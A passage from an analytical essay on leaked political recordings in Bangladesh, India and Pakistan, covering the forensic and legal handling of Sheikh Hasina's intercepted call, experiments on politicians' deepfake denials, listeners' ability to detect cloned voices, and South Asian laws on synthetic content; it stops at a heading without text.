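The National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC), the state body that intercepted communications under Hasina, made the recording. Pakistan's agencies have avoided confirming their taps, but after Hasina's government fell in Bangladesh, its successor could open the surveillance archive.

Tanvir Hasan Zoha, an investigator, told the court that on 23 December 2024 he seized 69 audio clips of Hasina's calls from the NTMC, along with call records for three phone numbers, while an NTMC engineer supervised. Digibangla Tech's *Audio Allegations* (2025) reports that the police's Criminal Investigation Department (CID) confirmed the voices of Hasina and Taposh on 16 January. If Zoha's testimony is accurate, the state had the recording at least two months before the public heard it, so it can't have originated with whoever posted the leak.

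This chain of custody has weaknesses. Zoha was a prosecutor as well as an investigator. The files had also spent 140 days under a government hostile to Hasina before he seized them.

#### What the examiners found

The BBC's investigative unit, BBC Eye, gave the leaked copy to Earshot, a group that specialises in audio investigations. Earshot found no evidence of editing and thought it highly unlikely that the speech was synthetic. Its examiners studied the rhythm, intonation and breathing, and found mains hum throughout the recording and a consistent level of background noise.

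The hum is weaker evidence against manipulation than the BBC suggested. Earshot concluded that somebody had probably played the call through a speaker in a room and recorded it again, so much of the hum could come from that room. If so, an unbroken hum shows that nobody cut the second recording, but somebody could have cut the call before playing it. The BBC also doesn't report that Earshot matched the hum to a log of Bangladesh's electricity grid, which could have dated the second recording.

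For all these reasons, the copy from the NTMC would have been much better to test.

For its investigation *'Shoot directly'*, the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star commissioned another analysis from the non-profit Tech Global Institute, which found that alteration was highly unlikely and that the speakers were most likely Hasina and Taposh. Al Jazeera had its own experts check for AI and compare the voices. Together, these results are weaker evidence than three separate tests would normally be, because copies of the same leaked file could share the same undetected flaw.

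The police voice match doesn't rule out a cloned voice. The Daily Star's *July uprising* reports that the CID inspector who confirmed the voices in January later gave the same result in a murder trial in which Hasina wasn't a suspect. The inspector was probably repeating the original finding.

#### Facts outside the recording

The Daily Star obtained documents showing that the call took place on 18 July and went to a number registered to the prime minister's office. Official telephone directories confirmed Taposh's number. A forger would therefore have had to either invent a conversation to match a real call between these two phones or falsify the call records too.

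Other records also fit what the speaker says. The speaker says helicopters are already in use, and flight documents show that some of the first took off at 2:10 that afternoon, hours before the call. Police documents seen by the BBC show that officers used military-grade rifles across Dhaka in the following days. The Daily Star counted at least 66 deaths on 19 July, the deadliest day of that month.

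Some of this evidence is weaker because a forger working months later would have known about the shootings and the helicopters. On 19 July the general secretary of Hasina's party, the Awami League, had publicly announced a "shoot-at-sight" order. The call records and flight times are stronger evidence because a forger was much less likely to know them.

The former police chief, Chowdhury Abdullah Al-Mamun, also testified that Hasina ordered the use of lethal weapons. He would have known about such an order, but he was a defendant who had become a state witness, and he received five years in prison while Hasina and her home minister received death sentences. A court should treat his account with caution, though it is easier to believe when a recording and documents support it.

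#### How the Awami League replied

The party gave several answers in July 2025. A spokesperson told the BBC that the party couldn't confirm whether the tape was authentic, and denied that it showed any "unlawful intention". The party told Al Jazeera that Hasina had never used the phrase "lethal weapons" and that the recording was "either cherry-picked, doctored or both." A senior official, AFM Bahauddin Nasim, told The Daily Star that it was "fabricated and AI-generated" and could not count as authentic until Hasina and Taposh acknowledged it.

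Hasina conceded more after the verdict. In *Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina Comments on the International Crimes Tribunal* (2025), she called the audio and transcripts "fragmentary" and said the prosecutors had taken them out of context. She denied ordering any killings and said security forces on the ground had operational control.

A fuller version of the call would test her claim about context. Al Jazeera quotes a longer passage in which the voice says she had held the forces back until then out of concern for the students' safety. This makes her sound more reluctant, but it also implies that she was no longer doing so.

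### The tribunal's judgment

On 17 November 2025 Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal, a domestic court despite its name, convicted Hasina in her absence of crimes against humanity. It relied on the Taposh call as evidence that she had ordered the use of drones, helicopters and lethal weapons. The judges cited the CID laboratory's finding that the conversations were genuine and not AI-generated. Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill* reports that the judges also listened to the recordings in court and thought they sounded authentic. Their impression adds very little, since listeners are poor at recognising cloned speech.

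The defence argued that nobody had properly tested the calls. The tribunal's chairman replied that the defence had offered no grounds for saying so, according to Asia News Network's *Ousted Bangladesh PM Sheikh Hasina sentenced to death for crimes against humanity*. Requiring grounds is a sensible response to a bare denial only if the defence has a fair chance to find them.

#### A genuine call that the judges may have misread

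The tribunal also used a call from 14 July 2024 between Hasina and the vice-chancellor of Dhaka University, in which it found that she disclosed an order to kill protesters. The journalist David Bergman disputes this finding, but not the call's authenticity, in Prothom Alo's *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation*.

Bergman's argument partly concerns the Bengali phrase *ami bole dichhi*, which the tribunal translated as "I have already ordered" in its findings but as "I have told you" in its transcript. He also points out that the prosecution named nobody who received such an order, that the police chief never mentioned one, and that nobody was killed the next day. He accepts that there is substantial evidence for the order of 18 July.

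This is a serious criticism because the 14 July call is the only direct evidence that Hasina had ordered killings by that stage. She received a life sentence on the charge that depends most on the call. Prosecutors have appealed to raise that sentence to death, so her punishment could depend on how the call is translated, which audio laboratories cannot settle.

### Was the trial fair?

A court can use a genuine recording in an unfair trial. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2025) objected that Hasina was tried in absentia, without a lawyer of her choice, and sentenced to death. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Fair Trial Concerns at Tribunal* (2026) reported that the tribunal restricts cross-examination and that, in other cases, prosecutors relied on witness statements containing almost identical passages. By July 2026, the tribunal had convicted 62 people, 42 of them in absentia, in six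 trials.

The barrister Arafat Hosen Khan (2026) argues in *Accountability as Instrument* that the judges admitted the recordings without a separate admissibility hearing and without asking whether the interception was legal. He also says that Hasina's court-appointed lawyer had no contact with her. The lawyer cross-examined Zoha about the recordings, but he couldn't ask Hasina what she remembered saying or which words she denied.

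Hasina is a strange beneficiary of Khan's objection to the interception, because her own government ran the system. The chief prosecutor, Tajul Islam, told Al Jazeera that Hasina can be heard on some calls saying she knew they were being recorded. That weakens her claim to privacy but doesn't provide a legal basis for the taps.

No higher court has reviewed the evidence. Hasina missed the 30-day deadline to appeal, and the prosecution's appeal still had no hearing date a year after the verdict, according to *Appeal unheard, extradition stuck a year after Sheikh Hasina’s death sentence* (2026). She remained in India, though there were reports that she might return in December 2026. Bangladesh's attorney general has said that another fugitive's pending late appeal could test whether Hasina can challenge the sentence, according to *AG Kazal cites delayed appeal as test of Hasina’s options* (2026).

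### Features the two cases share

Investigators in both cases had some evidence of where the recordings came from. Revanna's former driver admitted copying the videos, and the NTMC had the Hasina call in its archive.

Copies also existed before people had taken firm sides in public. This was more important in Bangladesh, where investigators had a copy from the agency that made the recording, so they didn't have to rely on a clip played through a speaker and posted online.

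Of the features these cases shared, independent examination was the weakest. Earshot and Tech Global Institute had no obvious tie to Bangladesh's government, but in its stated reasons the tribunal relied on a police laboratory. In Karnataka, the investigators answered to a Congress government that opposed Revanna's party. The evidence against him was persuasive mainly because it included a witness, DNA, marks on his body and the rooms in his family's houses, which would have been hard for those investigators to invent together.

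Both recordings also concerned violence, which leaves physical traces. An examiner can look for DNA after a rape, or for bullets and weapons records after a shooting. There may be no such evidence when a politician insults a colleague or discusses election tactics. A bribe can leave a financial trail, but often doesn't if it is paid in cash.

### How much did losing power matter?

Hasina controlled the NTMC when it recorded her, so no investigator could realistically have seized her calls in July 2024. Her police chief was also unlikely to testify against her while she was in office. The evidence became available because she fell from power, but her fall also gave her opponents control over which calls the court heard. Zoha seized 69 clips and submitted five recordings. Even if the court trusted all five, it would want the defence to have access to the other 64.

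Revanna's position changed less. A rival party already ran the state police when the videos appeared, and he was still a member of parliament. But in late May the BJP-led national government, his party's ally, began to cancel his diplomatic passport, and he lost his seat soon afterwards. The case took about 14 months from the first police report to the sentence, while rape trials in Karnataka average about 900 days, or 30 months, according to Open.

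The Manipur tapes are a useful comparison because N. Biren Singh still controlled the state's police when they appeared, and his party still governed nationally after he resigned. But the evidence was also weaker, because the source was hidden and the recording had been cut, so politics can't explain the whole difference.

Political change can explain who gets investigated and how quickly, but it can't explain why a scar on a defendant's hand matches one in a recording. In neither case did a court accept a disputed recording of a leader who still controlled the police, which would be a better test.

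## What the public believes

Voters judge a leaked recording long before any court does, often knowing little beyond the clip and the denial. Researchers can test whether a denial works by showing people a real scandal, varying the politician's reply, and comparing opinions afterwards.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, did this in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a real story about one of four politicians, two from each main party, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no reply or one of two false denials that the researchers had written:

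- An "uncertainty" denial played on how hard it is to know what is true when so much false information is about. One model for it was a remark by Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president: "You can forge anything these days."
- A "rallying" denial blamed the story on the politician's opponents, to bring supporters to the politician's defence.

Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each denial raised the combined support score in those two experiments.

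| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. In the 2021 experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read a story with no reply from the politician said they wouldn't support him or her. A denial cut that to between 32 and 34 per cent. Opposition fell slightly even among members of the rival party.

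The text groups read a transcript of the remarks that the others watched on video. Schiff and colleagues think denials mostly failed against video because people more readily believe what they can see. They also point to a difference in how the denials were worded. Against text, the politician only had to deny the story, but against video he claimed that the clip was a deepfake, which requires people to imagine a forger.

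The one success against video came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party feeling was high. By then, the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent. Either factor could explain the result, as could chance or a different mix of participants.

### What the American results leave open

The strongest results are for written reports, where participants had no recording to judge. The video results, which are closer to the case of a politician caught on tape, mostly show no clear effect. A leaked phone call is between the two, because the public hears a voice but sees nothing. All five experiments were also done before anyone could buy voice cloning for a few dollars.

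It isn't clear that calling a story fake works better than an ordinary denial. In another experiment, which used only text, Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty denial with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The uncertainty denial produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the flat denial, but the second difference was small enough to be chance. Politicians were denying things long before deepfakes, so the liar's dividend in the strict sense is only the benefit beyond an ordinary denial, and nobody has measured that well.

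The denials didn't reliably work by changing what people believed. Three of the experiments found no clear effect on belief in the scandal. The last asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 per cent with no reply to about 35 per cent with either denial. Some participants may simply like a politician who fights back.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that video was safe. They noted that participants had found half of the earlier videos somewhat familiar, and familiar material tends to seem truer. In early 2024 they showed people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. Those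 who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

This is a large effect, but part of the gap between lying and apologising could come from the damage an apology does by acknowledging the embarrassing video. Silence would have been a better baseline. In the study's statistical model, belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points, or about a sixth. The final sample was just 182 people, most of them students, and few would have felt any loyalty to a legislator in Texas or Connecticut.

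No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of falsely denying an audio recording anywhere, or any kind of recording in Pakistan or India. The claim that South Asian politicians benefit from dismissing real recordings as AI fabrications therefore rests on American and German evidence, and on a plausible argument that Chesney and Citron made in 2019.

### Partisans who need no denial

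Many people reject a damaging clip of their own side before the politician has said anything about it. In autumn 2020 Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to sort real news clips from deepfakes. In one real clip, which had been leaked, Barack Obama seemed to hint to Russia's president at a post-election deal. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic but only 20 per cent of Democrats did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Democrats were also less likely to believe a clip that reflected well on the other side. When shown a real clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19, 58 per cent of Democrats accepted it, compared with 81 per cent of Republicans.

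These gaps are bigger than most of the effects of denials. If Pakistanis and Indians judge tapes the same way, a party's voters will discount a real recording of their leader even without a denial, and a denial will mainly give them an argument to use with other people.

In the other half of the study, participants saw a made-up scandal about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. It fooled 42 per cent of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44 per cent of those who heard it as audio and 42 per cent of those who read it as text, so the video was no more convincing than the other formats. In the sorting task, wilder fakes were easier to spot. Participants correctly identified a fake Trump resignation 89 per cent of the time, but a fake of Hillary Clinton discussing a tax plan only 21 per cent of the time. This suggests that a fake of a minister in Lahore or Mumbai would do more damage if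 it contained a believable remark about a contractor than if it contained a confession to treason.

### Can listeners hear a cloned voice?

The largest listening test is an online game. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players, who heard one English clip at a time and called it real or fake. The paper compares these judgments with results from the same game in 2021.

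| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips that players called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips that players called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech. I think only one of these two conclusions is justified.

 

These players rejected more real clips but caught no more fakes. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes too, so they had also become worse at telling real from fake, probably because the fakes had improved. The real clips had also changed. Some came from a collection published only in 2022 and may have been harder to judge.

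In 2021 players were about 2.7 times as likely to call a fake clip fake as to call a real clip fake. By 2026 the ratio had fallen to about 2. If 5 per cent of disputed clips are fake, a clip that a 2026 player calls fake has a less than 10 per cent chance of being fake.

Voters would probably do worse than the players, who learned the right answer after each clip. With that training, which voters don't get, players' accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after fifteen. Players caught only 61.3 per cent of fakes made with commercial voice-cloning services, which a political forger could easily use.

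*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) reports a much smaller test with a harder task, in which 47 people marked the parts of each recording that they thought were synthetic. They detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance. Labels about where a recording came from made no overall difference to their accuracy. The listeners did rate the sound quality of real and synthetic speech differently, so they noticed a difference but didn't recognise it as a sign that the speech was synthetic.

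*Human perception of audio deepfakes* describes a test in which 54 native speakers of Spanish and Japanese judged whether 80 clips were real or fake. They were right 59 per cent of the time and did better in their own language. Unlike the players of the English game, they tended to call clips real.

There seem to be no comparable published figures for Urdu or Hindi. In the nearest work, researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) presented true and false news stories as audio deepfakes and varied whose voice people heard. LUMS's *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026) describes this design but gives no results. Because every story used a synthetic voice, the experiment can show whether a famous voice makes a story more believable, but not whether Pakistanis can hear that a voice is cloned.

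### Warnings that make people doubt everything

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments that tested warning people about deepfakes. The warnings made people more likely to call political videos fake, including real ones, and didn't make them better at spotting the fakes.

The value of such a warning depends on what share of the clips people see are fake. If it leads 10 more people in every 100 to reject a fake clip and 5 more to reject a real one, it reduces mistakes only when more than a third of the clips are fake. Researchers have found far lower rates of AI content on Indian WhatsApp, where the same warning would cause more mistakes than it prevented. A warning could still make sense for a specific clip that fact-checkers have traced to its source.

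The best South Asian evidence on teaching people to spot falsehoods comes from Lahore. Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, recruited 750 social media users in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods by going to their homes, because online panels tend to miss people with few digital skills. They divided the participants into three equal groups:

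1. One group got no training.
2. A second watched a three-minute Urdu video with tips, such as checking for a missing source or language meant to provoke.
3. A third watched the video, and then an interviewer went through the false stories they had just judged and explained the giveaways in each.

The video alone had no significant effect. Adding personal feedback improved people's ability to identify false stories by 0.14 standard deviations. Women who received the feedback, however, became more likely to reject true stories as well as false ones, so they did not get better at telling them apart. The improvement came mainly from men and from people who already had better digital skills.

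The trial used ordinary news posts, which participants saw as printed screenshots and heard read aloud. The video's tips about sources and spelling don't work well for leaked calls, which have no named source even when they are real. A viewer who applied the tips carefully might reject every genuine leak.

Indian trials have been less encouraging. Ali and Qazi describe one in which Sumitra Badrinathan taught people in person to use a fact-checking site and search for an image's origin, but found no significant improvement. In another, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, written tips helped well-educated Indians online, though the benefit faded. The same advice had no effect on villagers who heard it from an interviewer.

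A later Lahore trial covers deepfakes directly. In *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations*, Ali, Qazi and Raza (2023) planned to test four kinds of training on 2,800 people, including one that teaches them to use a fact-checking service. The registry entry, last updated in January 2024, lists no results. The trial's main measure is how often people correctly judge news as true or false. That figure could improve even if people came to doubt more true stories, so it would be important to report mistakes about true and false stories separately.

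### Party, religion and trust in the news

The American partisan gap may not fully apply to India, where a recording can offend people as members of a caste, region or religion as well as supporters of a party. *Preaching to the converted*, which reports an experiment in a representative survey after an Indian election, argues that a false campaign claim seen as partisan will appeal only to people who already support the party behind it, whereas one that touches a shared social identity might win over others too.

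The same reasoning would apply to disputed recordings. Voters who hear a clip of a minister discussing legislators' loyalties have little to react to except party. The video that seemed to show Bhagwant Mann insulting the Sikh Gurus could offend a Sikh who had voted for AAP, so party loyalty might protect Mann less. This is a guess that a survey in Punjab could test.

*The Politics of Exposure* describes a presumption that leaked audio is true, but no survey appears to have measured how many Pakistanis share it. It could be common among people who talk about leaks on television and rare among everyone else.

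General surveys are a poor substitute for questions about particular recordings. In a 2024 survey by McAfee, a company that sells security software, nearly 75 per cent of Indian internet users said they had come across deepfakes. But people can only report the fakes they noticed, and they may include real clips that they wrongly doubted. Distrust of television news is also a weak predictor of how someone will judge a particular tape. In the German experiment, people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but the correlation was only −0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation.

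### Belief, blame and votes

Believing that a clip is real, thinking worse of the politician and voting differently are separate outcomes, but commentators often treat them as one. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) argues that researchers often measure only whether people find a fake credible, and miss its other effects.

In a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people, some of the Americans watched an altered video in which Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* reports that the experiment's fake videos hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised them as fake, though mostly for a short time. A politician's reputation may therefore still suffer after they prove that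 a clip is fake.

Evidence is mixed on whether fake video does more harm than fake text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Barari and colleagues had found little difference between video and text. Dan also found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

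People can also believe a recording is real without changing their opinions or votes. For example, five people who voted for a hypothetical minister last time could all believe a recording of the minister telling a contractor how much to pay, and still vote for the minister again.

| Believes the clip? | Blames the minister? | Next vote |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Switches to the opposition |
| Yes | Yes | Stays, because the opposition seems worse |
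| Yes | No, since every party takes a cut | Stays |
| No, and never would have | No | Stays |
| No, because of the denial | No | Stays |

Four of the five voters stay with the minister, but only one stays because of the denial. An election result shows how many stayed but not why, so the minister's adviser would conclude that calling the recording AI-generated had worked.

Election results are even harder to interpret. Independents loyal to Imran Khan won more seats than any party in February 2024, after a year and a half of leaked calls that he and his allies had often dismissed as doctored. Some of their voters may have believed him, while others may have thought the calls were real and taken them as proof that the agencies were targeting him. Shehbaz Sharif, whose side never called its own leaked tapes fake, became prime minister again after the same election. PTI's allegations of rigging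 also make the vote totals a doubtful measure of opinion.

Comparing politicians who denied a tape with those who didn't wouldn't show whether the public believes denials. Politicians deny a tape when they expect the denial to work, and that decision depends on their party's loyalty, the quality of the clip and the seriousness of the words. Election defeats are just as hard to interpret. Prajwal Revanna lost his seat, but that doesn't show how many of his voters believed the videos were doctored.

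### An experiment for Pakistan or India

A good test would assign the denial at random, so that the groups differed only in whether they heard it. It would use local recordings that people could play on a phone, in the language in which they first spread. Some should be genuine clips that the speakers have acknowledged, and others fakes whose original footage is public, such as the doctored speech of Sohail Afridi. If denials reduced belief in the fakes much more than in the genuine clips, listeners would be using the denials sensibly. If belief in both fell equally, denials would help politicians who lie about genuine clips as much as those targeted by fakes.

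Each participant would get one of four responses to the clip: silence, a flat denial, a claim that AI made it, or a complaint about phone tapping. Comparing the flat denial with the AI claim would measure the extra benefit of blaming AI, which the American experiments couldn't establish.

Interviewers should ask about party loyalty before playing a clip, because the clip could change the answer. In Pakistan they should also ask what people think of the army, since many will judge a tape by who they suspect of making it. After playing the clip, they should ask separately whether it is real, whether the speaker did wrong, and how the respondent would vote, and repeat the questions some weeks later. Letting people enter their answers privately on a tablet would help those who are afraid to tell a stranger what they think of the authorities.

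A study would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. It would need roughly four times as many, or nearly 1,600 a group, to detect whether a denial works that much better on a party's supporters than on everyone else. The planned Lahore trial had 700 in each group.

Schiff and colleagues avoided influencing a live election by choosing politicians who had left office, and they told participants afterwards which replies were invented. But retired politicians would arouse weaker loyalties, and loyalty is a large part of what needs testing. If researchers used serving politicians, an invented denial could spread outside the experiment as another fabrication. They could use only denials that the politicians really issued, but they would then have fewer replies to compare for each clip.

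## Laws against fake content and who applies them

Courts and laboratories usually reach a conclusion about a recording long after voters have. India and Pakistan have therefore given officials powers to act against fake content without waiting for a trial. These powers help victims only if the official using them can tell a fake from a genuine leak and has no reason to favor either conclusion.

### India's rules on synthetic content

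India regulates online platforms mainly through its IT Rules of 2021. A platform that follows them keeps its "safe harbour", meaning it isn't liable for what its users post. On 10 February 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) extended the rules to what it calls synthetically generated information. The changes took effect ten days later.

The new definition, quoted by the law firm Fox Mandal, covers sound or video "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" with a computer so that it seems authentic and people are likely to mistake it for a real person or event. The FAQ in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* gives voice cloning as an example. The definition does not cover AI-written text.

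This definition is narrower than "fake" in some ways, because it leaves out a good mimic's impression and a genuine clip with a false caption, but it is also very broad, because it covers recordings altered without AI. The ministry exempts good-faith editing only if the edit doesn't "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the meaning or context, ThePrint reported. An official could therefore argue that a leaker who cut an hour's conversation down to ninety seconds has made synthetic content, even if every remaining word is real. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

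The amendments also shortened the time that platforms have to respond.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An order from a court or an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Another complaint asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

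According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, lawful synthetic content must carry a prominent label and permanent metadata, including an identifier that links it to the service that made it. Platforms with more than 5 million Indian users must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, and check the answer. The check matters because a forger will say no, and a party worker who received a leaked call on WhatsApp doesn't know whether it is synthetic.

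Platforms must try to block some synthetic content altogether, including deepfakes of people saying things they never said. To apply this rule to a leaked call, a platform would have to know whether the minister said the words, which the parties dispute.

Platforms cannot examine a recording within the three-hour deadline for deleting a link, so in practice they rely on whoever sent the order. MeitY says a police officer who sends such an order must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general and must give reasons. Officials send many of these orders through Sahyog, a government portal. It carried more than 2,300 blocking orders to 19 platforms between October 2024 and October 2025, according to The Wire.

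A platform that ignores an order risks losing its safe harbour. ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee found no platform had ever lost it over a late removal. Still, a company has little reason to defend a user's post when deleting it takes almost no effort.

X challenged the system and lost in the Karnataka High Court in September 2025. In the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court stayed X's appeal and three related cases while it considered the government's request that it hear them itself (Supreme Court of India, 2026). Officials could still use the portal in the meantime. On 11 September, the Bombay High Court postponed two of the four cases, brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani, without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026).

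### The government as fact-checker

An earlier amendment, from 2023, would have let the national government set up a fact-check unit to identify "fake, false or misleading" posts about its own business. Platforms that kept such posts up would have risked their safe harbour. If a minister's call about a defence contract had leaked, the government itself could have ruled on whether the recording was fake.

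Kamra and others also challenged this rule. Two Bombay High Court judges disagreed with each other in January 2024, and a third broke the tie against the government that September. The court found that the rule restricted speech beyond what the Constitution allows, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. Bawa (2026) reported in *'Important Issue'* that the Supreme Court agreed on 10 March 2026 to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the judgment in the meantime.

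At that hearing Kamra's side asked who decides what is fake. The Wire reported that the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake". That may be true of a doctored press conference, because anyone can find the original, but neither listeners nor laboratories can reliably recognise a cloned voice on a phone call.

The Bombay ruling stops the government from attaching legal consequences to its own finding that a post is false, but an official can still order the same post removed as unlawful through Sahyog.

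### What the Election Commission asks of parties

India's Election Commission has its own rules for parties. In May 2024, during the national election, it told them to take down deepfakes within three hours of noticing them. In October 2025, before the Bihar state election, it told them to label AI material across at least 10 per cent of the picture, or for the first 10 per cent of an audio clip, and to name whoever was responsible for it. Parties also had to record who made each item and when, and avoid misleading imitations of anyone's face or voice without consent.

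The labels suit parties that use AI openly, such as campaigns that clone their own leaders. The rules do much less about anonymous clips, because the three-hour deadline starts only when a party notices that a clip is fake. A party that insists a rival's voice note is genuine can claim that it hasn't noticed a fake. Pakistan's Election Commission doesn't appear to have issued comparable instructions on AI.

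### Pakistan's false-information offence

In January 2025 Pakistan's parliament amended the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), the country's main cybercrime law. A new section, 26A, makes it a crime to spread information that a person "knows or has reason to believe to be false or fake" and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The section applies whether or not anyone used AI. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 2 million rupees (about $7,000), or both.

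The amendments also created four bodies.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority | Registers platforms and orders them to remove or block content |
| Social Media Complaint Council | Takes complaints from the public |
| Social Media Protection Tribunal | Hears challenges to the authority's decisions |
| National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency | Investigates offences, in place of the FIA's cybercrime wing |

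The government appoints the people who run the bodies that apply the law. Anyone harmed by false information can apply to the authority, which has 24 hours to act. But the authority can also block content that casts "aspersions" on judges, the armed forces or members of parliament, which could include a genuine leak.

The words "reason to believe" could make a leaked recording dangerous to share after a false denial. If a minister calls a tape fake and a journalist then shares it, a prosecutor could argue that the denial gave the journalist reason to believe the tape was false. The prosecution would still have to prove the falsehood at trial, but the journalist might spend some weeks in custody first.

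Officials also share unverified recordings. Talal Chaudhry, the state minister for the interior, posted the alleged call between protest leaders in Rawalakot. In theory he took the same legal risk as anyone else, but the investigators would have come from an agency under his own ministry.

### Raghav Chadha's complaint

Raghav Chadha, a member of India's upper house from Punjab, left AAP for the BJP in the spring of 2026. Mocking posts followed, many of them made with AI, and some suggested that he had sold himself for money. He sued the platforms and the posts' unknown creators in the Delhi High Court, listing the creators as "Ashok Kumar", the name Indian lawyers use for an unknown defendant.

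Raghav Chadha wanted the posts removed within 24 hours, future copies removed whenever he reported them, and the uploaders' names, phone numbers and email addresses disclosed, according to RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Declines to Ban AI-Generated Political Criticism of Raghav Chadha*. At a hearing on 21 May, the court asked whether a politician could be so "sensitive" about criticism of a political decision, ThePrint's *Thin line between defamation, political criticism* (2026) reported. Chadha's lawyer later dropped, for the time being, the argument that the posts misused his face and voice, and relied on defamation alone.

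Justice Subramonium Prasad ruled on 52 items on 1 July. He left 46 online because he considered them satire about Chadha's politics, on matters such as changing parties, alliances and policy, which a politician has to tolerate. He found the other six profane and vulgar and ordered the platforms to remove them within two weeks. (LiveLaw (2026) reports five, but SCC Online's *Public Figures Must Tolerate Political Satire, But Not Vulgar AI Deepfakes* lists six by number.) The platforms also had to give Chadha the uploaders' basic account details and internet addresses.

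So the posts could have stayed up for 55 days after the May hearing, which is a long time for a victim even though courts usually take longer.

Neither RawLaw nor SCC Online mentions a forensic test, and the judge didn't need one. Satire works without anyone thinking it is real, and a vulgar picture can be degrading whether or not viewers know that a computer made it. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a believable fake of Chadha agreeing on a price for changing parties.

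In that case the only dispute would be whether the recording is authentic. The judge applied an old rule that a court should stop publication before trial only if the material is malicious or "palpably false". A convincing voice clone isn't palpably false, so a judge who followed the rule strictly would leave it up. The rule protects true leaks for the same reason. I don't see how rewording the rule would let a judge remove the clone quickly and keep the leak up without some evidence of which is which.

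On 12 August 2026, a Chandigarh court gave Meta 72 hours to remove a video that put the face, beard and turban of Sukhpal Singh Khaira, a Congress legislator in Punjab, on an AI-generated body in an off-shoulder dress. The judge found the video "apparently defamatory, objectionable and AI generated", according to Bar and Bench's *Chandigarh court directs Meta to remove AI-generated video of Punjab MLA*. He seems to have based that finding on looking at the video. Meta said it had no knowledge of the content and would comply with the court's direction. The judge didn't expressly grant Khaira's request for the uploaders' details.

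### The case for removing fakes within hours

The fake message in Imran Khan's voice announcing an election boycott appeared one day before Pakistan voted. A court order two weeks later would have come too late to affect the vote. PTI denied the message the same day, so an honest official could have ordered it removed that afternoon with little risk of being wrong.

The risk of riots is the other reason to act quickly. Madhyamam reports that the police case over the captioned clip of Atishi began with a complaint from Iqbal Singh. According to NDTV, the court ordered the clip's removal after the state laboratory had tested it, citing a serious risk to public order and religious harmony in Punjab. Someone who doubts the laboratory's finding could still think it sensible to restrict such a clip for a few days.

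Victims also complain that fakes come back. In February 2026, Indian fact-checkers exposed a clip of Shashi Tharoor praising Pakistan's diplomacy as fake. In May he was in the Delhi High Court over repeated fakes of the same kind. The court told X to take one down and Meta to keep others inaccessible, The Week (2026) reported. Fact-checks don't remove fakes, and a politician can't realistically post a denial under every copy.

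### The case against

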